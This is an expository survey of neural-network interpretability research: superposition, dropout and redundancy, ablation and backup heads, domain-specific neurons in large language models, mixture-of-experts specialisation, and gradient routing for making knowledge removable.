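Superposition works best when features are rarely active. Suppose one unit holds the difference between two features, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. The next layer can recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are active, because h and both outputs are then 0. If each feature is independently active in 1% of inputs, this happens in about one of every 10,000 inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a linear readout would do much worse, leaving at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

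Polysemantic units alone don't prove that a layer is in superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also stresses. The small network whose hidden units hold x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ has polysemantic units, but it represents only two features in two dimensions, along orthogonal directions. The mixed six-unit design isn't in superposition either, since it has six units for only three signals.

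A small experiment posted on a forum tested how dropout affects superposition. The networks had to reconstruct five features from two hidden units. When the features were rarely active, networks without dropout represented all five, with directions arranged in a pentagon. Networks with dropout never represented more than four, in two pairs of opposite directions that lined up with the hidden units. In larger networks, dropout also reduced superposition when features were rarely active.

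A likely reason is that a feature spread over more units has a greater chance of losing at least one of them. If each unit has a 40% chance of being silenced, a feature in one unit stays intact 60% of the time, but a feature spread over three units stays fully intact only 22% of the time. Spreading therefore hurts when the network needs all the units to read the feature, though it helps when the units are backups for one another.

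Dropout didn't reduce superposition in every case. It seemed to encourage a little sharing when features were active most of the time and some mattered more than others. Dropout also made reconstruction worse. But a network without dropout still had more superposition when its training stopped at the same level of performance, so poor performance alone doesn't explain the difference.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a similar reduction in networks that learned three tasks. Each task was a parity problem on four bits, which means reporting whether an odd number of them are on. To count features, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a long list. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features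 is

F = eᴴ, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four directions with equal shares of the activation count as four features. If one direction has 70% and three others have 10% each, the four together count as 2.6 features. By this definition, a layer is in superposition if F exceeds its number of units.

F fell steadily, by up to 50%, as dropout increased, and narrow networks were the most sensitive. Bereska and colleagues suggest that backup copies use up capacity, so the network has to drop less important features. This would reconcile their result with Marshall and Kirchner's, because a layer can become more redundant while representing fewer features. But accuracy fell too, so some features may have disappeared because the networks were failing at the tasks.

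F counts features without assigning them to tasks, so a lower F doesn't mean that the tasks have separated. A higher Q doesn't mean that either, because of the near-copies that dropout creates.

### Spare capacity and accidental mixing

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies a simplified model in which the best use of limited capacity gives the most important features their own dimensions. Less important features share dimensions, and the least important get none. Protection against damage uses capacity, so it can move a feature from its own dimension to a shared one, or from a shared one to none. Whether the network shares more dimensions or represents fewer features depends on how much performance it would lose by dropping a feature.

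Adding units to a network reduces the pressure to mix several meanings in one unit. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that small networks had more single-meaning units when their layers were wider. The researchers also increased the number of single-meaning units without raising the loss by changing which solution training reached, so a mixed network may have had an alternative with less mixing and equally low loss.

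Noise can also mix features without protecting the network. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can put unrelated features in the same unit even when it has enough units to separate them. The random starting weights may link two features most strongly to the same unit, and training then strengthens both links. Either noise in the units or penalties in the loss can cause this.

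Such accidental sharing should become rarer as a layer grows. If each feature's strongest starting unit is random, 100 features in a layer of 1,000 units produce about five pairs that start in the same unit, while a layer of 10,000 units produces about one pair every two runs. Because sharing can arise by chance, finding a unit that serves two tasks in a noisy network doesn't show that the sharing protects either task from damage. To test that, one would have to damage the network and compare it with an unmixed version.

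### Errors in the weights

Noise in the weights has a more predictable effect, at least in two-layer linear networks. Braun and colleagues prove that it favours solutions with small hidden activity and small output weights. In these solutions, the training data completely determine how similar the hidden activity is for any two inputs. They call such representations task-specific.

Rotating the hidden layer leaves both the similarities and the robustness unchanged, so neither shows whether each task has its own group of units. In the copying network with two inputs and two outputs, if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal spread and every weight has the same amount of noise, the layout affects the extra loss only through the sum of the squared weights. Weight noise therefore can't rule out one layout in favor of another with the same sum.

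| What the hidden units hold | Sum of squared weights | What separates the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 4 | Individual units |
| (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | 4 | A rotation |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₂ | 6 | Only a map that also skews the axes |

Weight noise therefore doesn't favor separate units over the evenly mixed ones, but it does disfavor the last solution. For linear tasks with separate outputs and separate, uncorrelated inputs of equal spread, the most robust solutions place the tasks in directions at right angles to each other. The tasks then occupy separate subspaces, even if every unit serves both tasks.

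Copies don't protect against weight noise as simply as they protect against silent units. Suppose we replace one unit with two identical copies and halve their output weights. Errors in the copies' input weights partly cancel, which halves the extra loss from those errors. But there are now two output weights with errors instead of one, which doubles the extra loss from output errors. Whether copying helps overall depends on the relative size of these two losses.

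Braun and colleagues saw something like this in ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. They enlarged trained networks in several ways that left every output unchanged, then added noise to the weights. Duplicating units averaged out some of the noise, so networks with duplicated units lost accuracy more slowly than networks with other kinds of extra units, though still faster than the originals.

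### Noise that arrives with the inputs

Internal copies cannot correct an error in the input, because every copy contains the same error. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, the harm from input noise depends only on the overall map from inputs to outputs. Separate and mixed hidden layers that compute the same map are equally robust to input noise, so the noise does not favor either arrangement.

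Nonlinear networks can behave differently. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks to handle random noise, and the networks developed specialised units that were seldom active. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) also reports that more robust classifiers tend to rely on features with a single meaning, and suggests that well-separated features are less likely to overfit to noise.

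The evolved networks in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) seem to support the same conclusion. Each controlled a simple agent that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Some were Markov Brains, which are networks of logic gates whose connections can evolve freely. Others were LSTMs or ordinary recurrent networks. Each network had ten hidden units, except the LSTMs, which had ten of each kind.

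The researchers measured how much information each unit held about a block's size, direction and location, beyond what the sensors showed at that moment. They then calculated how "smeared" the information was. If a unit holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location, its overlap is the sum of the smaller value in each pair:

0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7

A second score compares units instead of concepts, adding up the overlap between every pair of units that hold information about the same concept. Both scores were lowest for Markov Brains and highest for ordinary recurrent networks. Among networks that had evolved perfect performance, Markov Brains also performed best when random values replaced some sensor readings, and ordinary recurrent networks performed worst.

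This is weak evidence that mixing itself makes networks fragile. The three types differ in much more than how smeared their information is; for example, the Markov Brains use on-off signals, while the other two use continuous ones. Hintze and colleagues' trend line runs through only three averages, one for each type. In addition, the noise was in the sensors, where internal backups can't do much.

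The second score also wrongly counts backup copies as smearing. In the six-unit example, it would be 6 bits for the separate design and only 2 for the mixed one. The first score would be zero for both, since a unit for "A differs from B" carries no information about A alone or B alone. Neither score would show that the mixed design shares units between A and B.

Adversarial training exposes a network to inputs deliberately altered to fool it. An influential hypothesis held that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, so adversarial training should reduce the number of features. Bereska and colleagues found that the effect could go either way:

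| Condition | Change in the effective number of features |
|---|---|
| Two classes of image | Up to twice as many |
| Ten classes of image | Up to 60% fewer |
| Single-layer networks with only 8 units | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| Single-layer networks with 512 units | More, even with ten classes |

The researchers' explanation is that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defence, while a network without it has to concentrate on fewer. In some networks, though, mild adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it, which they can't explain.

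In one large image network, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. In a version a quarter as wide, the gain in the deepest layers disappeared. Each network had only one classification task, so any additional features served that task and didn't have to connect it to another.

### Where the backups go

Protection entangles independent tasks only if their backups share units, and a network with spare units may gain little from sharing. In the six-unit example, mixing raises the chance of keeping both bits from 0.947 to 0.977. Adding one more copy of each bit to the separate design instead raises it to (1 − 0.3⁴)² = 0.984. This takes two extra units, but the mixed design also needs extra units to recover A and B from its combined signal. If those units can fail too, the advantage of separate copies is even larger.

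The closest test on trained networks supports this. Qian and colleagues trained a network on four unrelated functions with 5% dropout, and it still kept the functions in separate groups of units. Its hidden layers were wide enough for each function to have several units of its own. The same amount of dropout might well produce a different result if there were too few units for that, or if the tasks could share steps.

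Spreading the copies of each bit across different places also protects against failures that strike neighbouring units together. Suppose the six units are split equally between two places, and each place independently has a 10% chance of failing completely. If one place holds all the copies of A and the other holds all the copies of B, both bits survive only 81% of the time. If one place holds two copies of A and one of B, and the other holds one of A and two of B, both bits survive 99% of the time.

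The second arrangement blurs the modules on a map of the network because both places serve both bits, although each unit still serves only one bit. The mixed design, with one copy of each of its three signals in each place, would also survive 99% of the time, so mixing the bits within units adds no protection against this kind of failure.

Ablating the same network could therefore give opposite results, depending on which units are silenced. If each of the two places holds copies of both A and B, silencing either place would do no harm, but silencing every copy of A in both places would destroy A and leave B intact.

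## Large language models: separate groups on a shared base

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and gave each one its own inputs, outputs or rule signal. A large language model instead learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge mixture of text that doesn't mark where one task stops and another starts. The tasks aren't fully independent either. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that predicting the next word in a detective novel can require deduction, a guess at someone's motives and some physics. All of these also depend on parsing the sentence.

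The usual architecture, the transformer, adds more sharing. For every token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds two updates to it:

new stream = old stream + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part computes with hidden units, called neurons. Every layer reads from and writes to the same stream, so no task has its own route to the output. Tasks can separate only by using different heads and neurons, or different directions in the stream, such as the subspaces for grammar and meaning that Saha and colleagues looked for.

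### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks came from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score on a pair was

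(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × slope

The slope is how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes per unit of the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "the keys" and 1 for "the key", and the slope is 0.2, its score for the choice between "are" and "is" is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The score estimates the effect of swapping one activation for the other, which avoids testing more than a million neurons one at a time.

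For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means that two tasks shared about 23% and 6% of their listed neurons, respectively. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

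An overlap of 3.0% is small, but two random lists would overlap by only 0.05%. Part of the excess probably arises because the top neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model did a different task. The new values came from the second task's alternative prompt, so they pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

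| Domain of the replaced neurons | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons, which raises the average. With the four domains weighted equally, the losses are 19.1 and 2.4 points, a ratio of about eight instead of ten. The pattern held in all six models, but the difference for social reasoning wasn't statistically significant.

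Language and reasoning are the most clearly separated. Language tasks lost 20.4 points when the researchers replaced language neurons but only 0.4 when they replaced another domain's. In both directions, replacing a domain's neurons mostly hurt that domain's own tasks.

Shared vocabulary within a domain does not seem to fully explain the groups. Grouping the prompts by a standard measure of sentence similarity gave an agreement score of only 0.39, and grouping them by one model's input representations gave 0.04. In GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones, the language tasks formed a separate group, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another.

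The losses depend heavily on the replacement values. In one model, replacing formal-reasoning neurons with misleading values lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting them to their average lowered it by 8.0 and setting them to zero by 6.2. For physical reasoning, the three losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7. All three methods still did more harm within a domain than across domains. Misleading values in these neurons can therefore disrupt the model's reasoning in their own domain, but the model can still perform most of that reasoning without them.

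### What the top neurons leave out

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cutoffs because the top 0.1% leaves out nearly all the neurons. The overlaps below are averages over the six models. The losses come from one model, with the four domains weighted equally.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Loss, same domain | Loss, different domains |
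|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Longer lists overlap more by chance, but for lists containing 5% of the neurons, chance alone would give an overlap of only 2.6%. The neurons that matter most to a task are therefore fairly specific to its domain, while many of the less important ones are shared by several domains. Replacing 5% of the neurons also harms the other domains, lowering their scores by 16.6 points.

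The scoring method also hides some sharing. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much the answer depends on it. To solve 86 + 15 or 86 + 16, a model has to read the digits and recognise an addition problem, and neurons that do this equally for both prompts are left off the list. The scores cover only the last token of the prompt and exclude attention heads. A low overlap therefore shows that tasks use different neurons to choose between answers, but the tasks could still share much of the earlier computation.

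### Why harm can run in one direction

Layers run in order, so two tasks can interfere with each other unequally. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) looked for neurons in GPT-2 Medium that were more active for a particular task than for neutral text, and multiplied their activations while the model ran. Of the model's 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, layer 8 was the best place to amplify arithmetic neurons and layer 21 the best place to amplify poetry neurons.

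Multiplying 15 arithmetic neurons by 2.5 lowered the fluency of the model's poetry by 8 to 12 points, while amplifying the poetry neurons did not meaningfully affect arithmetic. A change in layer 8 alters the stream that all 15 later layers read, including layer 21. By the time layer 21 runs, layer 8 has already processed that token, and only two layers remain.

Layer order can't be the whole explanation, because the arithmetic answer still has to pass through the end of the stream, where the amplified poetry neurons could have disturbed it. Early changes also don't always spread. Han and colleagues found many language neurons in early layers, but replacing the top language neurons barely affected reasoning. The harm also depends on whether later layers use what has changed. Multiplying activations by 2.5 may push them to levels that later layers rarely receive, so a useful control would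 amplify 15 random neurons in layer 8 by the same amount.

### Shared steps and entangled skills

A model can use mostly the same components for two tasks that look unrelated. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two such tasks in GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school, then has to complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the other, it reads about three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one.

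Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most to at least one of the two tasks, 25 mattered to both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a word from earlier in the prompt. The tasks differ mainly in the step between detecting and copying. In the names task, a few heads signal which word the copying heads should ignore, while in the colours task, other heads signal which object the question is about.

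The model got 49.6% of the colour questions right. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to work as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The copying heads responded as expected from the name task, which is good evidence that both tasks use the same mechanism.

The two tasks share steps, so this isn't a case of independent tasks becoming mixed. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater shared essentially no heads with the name circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. Heads are much coarser than neurons, so two tasks could share a head but use different directions within it.

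Shared steps make a skill hard to cut out of a general network, and skills can be entangled even when they share no steps. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) first studied this in small networks that reported whether an odd number of selected bits were on. Two of the tasks used separate sets of nine bits. The researchers removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one task recoverable with a little retraining. The other task was often partly recoverable too, though this varied with the random starting weights.

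They could avoid this by first training on the wanted task with a penalty called group lasso:

R = Σ (length of each neuron's vector of weights)

A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the penalty. Like L1, this penalty can push weights to exactly zero, but it does so for all of a neuron's weights together. After this training, the researchers could remove more neurons without losing the task they wanted to keep, and they could no longer recover the other task.

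Researchers tried to keep only the ability to predict Python code in the language model Llama-3.2-1B. After some retraining, removing random neurons worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. Group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at predicting code, and pruning followed by retraining seemed more efficient than using group lasso.

This result is closer to those of Han and colleagues than it looks. Michaud and colleagues removed 30% to 80% of the neurons, so they kept many of the less important ones, which Han and colleagues found to be widely shared. Predicting a Python file also takes many skills, including reading English comments. And retraining can rebuild what pruning destroyed, so performance after retraining doesn't show where the skill was before pruning.

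Learning one skill can also depend on learning others. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on a task that combined four simpler ones. When the training included the simpler tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task, but without them none did, even after two billion examples. Training a network on only one skill therefore can't always replace cutting that skill out of a network trained on many.

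### Compensation after ablation

When the three main heads of GPT-2 small's name circuit are removed, backup heads make up for most of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, so a model can develop it without having units disabled during training.

Gong and colleagues also found that the backups are specific to the heads they replace. Removing the three main heads exposed the backups, but removing other sets of three heads did not, even though the damage was similar. So a researcher who doesn't know the main components can't expose their backups by damaging the model at random.

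Ahmad and colleagues disagree that compensating parts are dormant until something fails. They varied the strength of the main signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured another part's contribution to the answer, E. In most cases it followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Suppose a part has an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −3. It contributes −2 normally and 1 when the signal is gone. The same rule produces both values, though comparing only those two states makes the part seem to switch from opposing the answer to supporting it. A backup that activated only after a failure would show no change until the signal fell below some level. In all four models tested, lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads tested followed such a line, and all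 seven worked against the main signal.

Either mechanism could be hiding some of the damage across domains, where the loss was only 2.5 points, and could also explain why the same-domain losses were so small when Han and colleagues used average values. Compensation alone probably didn't create the large gap between same-domain and cross-domain losses, since it would have to work much better across domains than within them. Gong and colleagues' before-and-after comparison could test this, with one domain's neurons as the main group.

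### Do experts become modules?

Designers can also build some separation into a model. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and runs only the best few for each token. Some designs add a shared expert that runs for every token:

output = shared expert + Σ (router's weight × chosen expert)

The shared expert is meant to handle what all text has in common, leaving the others free to specialise.

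In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) grouped exam questions into nine subjects and recorded the routing in three models. In each layer, the same two to five routed experts received a large share of the router's weight in nearly every subject. The highest share was 70.5%, for four of the 64 routed experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which also has two shared experts.

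Suppressing this group in any one of the layers the researchers highlight lowered accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. In over a third of cases, the model then gave no answer. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with suppressing other experts. They usually recorded the routing at the last token of a question. If every question ended with the same answer prompt, this would make the subjects look more alike than they are.

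Experts may specialise in something narrower than a subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports that experts tend to perform small operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Single neurons in experts also identified concepts better than single neurons in ordinary models, especially when the router chose a small fraction of the experts. The comparison somewhat favours experts, because the researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

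Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, help to reconcile these findings. They measured each neuron's contribution to text in several domains, including mathematics, medicine and code, and kept the top 6.25%. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for different domains. (The first figure isn't comparable with the 12.9% above, because these are samples of the same kind of text and not different tasks.)

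Neurons listed for only one domain tended to be concentrated in certain experts. On average, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of these neurons for a given domain. The router also selected those experts more often for that domain, but they contained neurons for other domains too. Experts are therefore poor boundaries for modules, and removing a whole expert can harm several domains.

Sparse routing saves computation, but the unused experts still take up memory. Zhou and colleagues reduced this memory use by keeping only some of the neurons, chosen from across all the experts. Keeping 75% of the neurons preserved 91% to 98% of average performance, and keeping half cut memory use by 36% to 43%.

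### Sending updates to chosen parameters

Gradient routing imposes separation during training instead. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), every part of the network can contribute to the prediction, but a mask blocks some parts from learning from certain examples. If two weights would normally change by 0.5 and 0.3, a mask of 1 and 0 lets the first change by 0.5 and keeps the second fixed.

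In one test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructed them. Training on digits 0 to 4 could update only the first half of this code, and training on 5 to 9 only the second. A new decoder trained on the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. A code learned from 0 to 4 alone normally works for 5 to 9 too, so this separation doesn't happen by itself. Cloud and colleagues also needed an L1 penalty on the code. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda for the method, notes that this penalty can make the network perform worse.

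Cloud and colleagues routed updates for the word "California" to a single number in a language model's residual stream. Related words that they had not routed, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that number, an effect they call absorption. This probably happens because once one part of a network represents a feature, it reduces the error on related examples, leaving less error to train other parts to represent the same feature.

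Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and routed words from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, which they later deleted. When only some of these stories were labelled, deleting the neurons removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did.

The method can make models perform worse. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes models in which repeated passages could update only certain neurons, while other text updated the rest. These models did worse than ordinary ones even with the neurons reserved for repeated passages in place. Removing those neurons did further harm, which grew as training continued. Even when updates are blocked, the rest of the network can still use what those neurons write to the residual stream, so it can come to rely on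 them.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes two ways to reduce these drawbacks. One is to block only the changes to the protected weights, while letting the error signal pass through them to earlier layers. The other is to switch off the removable part while training on ordinary text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. But this second method can undermine absorption if some of the unwanted material is unlabelled and counts as ordinary text, because the rest of the network then has to learn that material while the removable part is off.

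*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) combines gradient routing with mixture-of-experts layers to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts. Hazardous text updates only the removable experts. General text updates only the original experts and can't use the removable ones. The router learns from both kinds of text. The attention heads and any shared experts stay frozen, so both kinds of text still depend on them.
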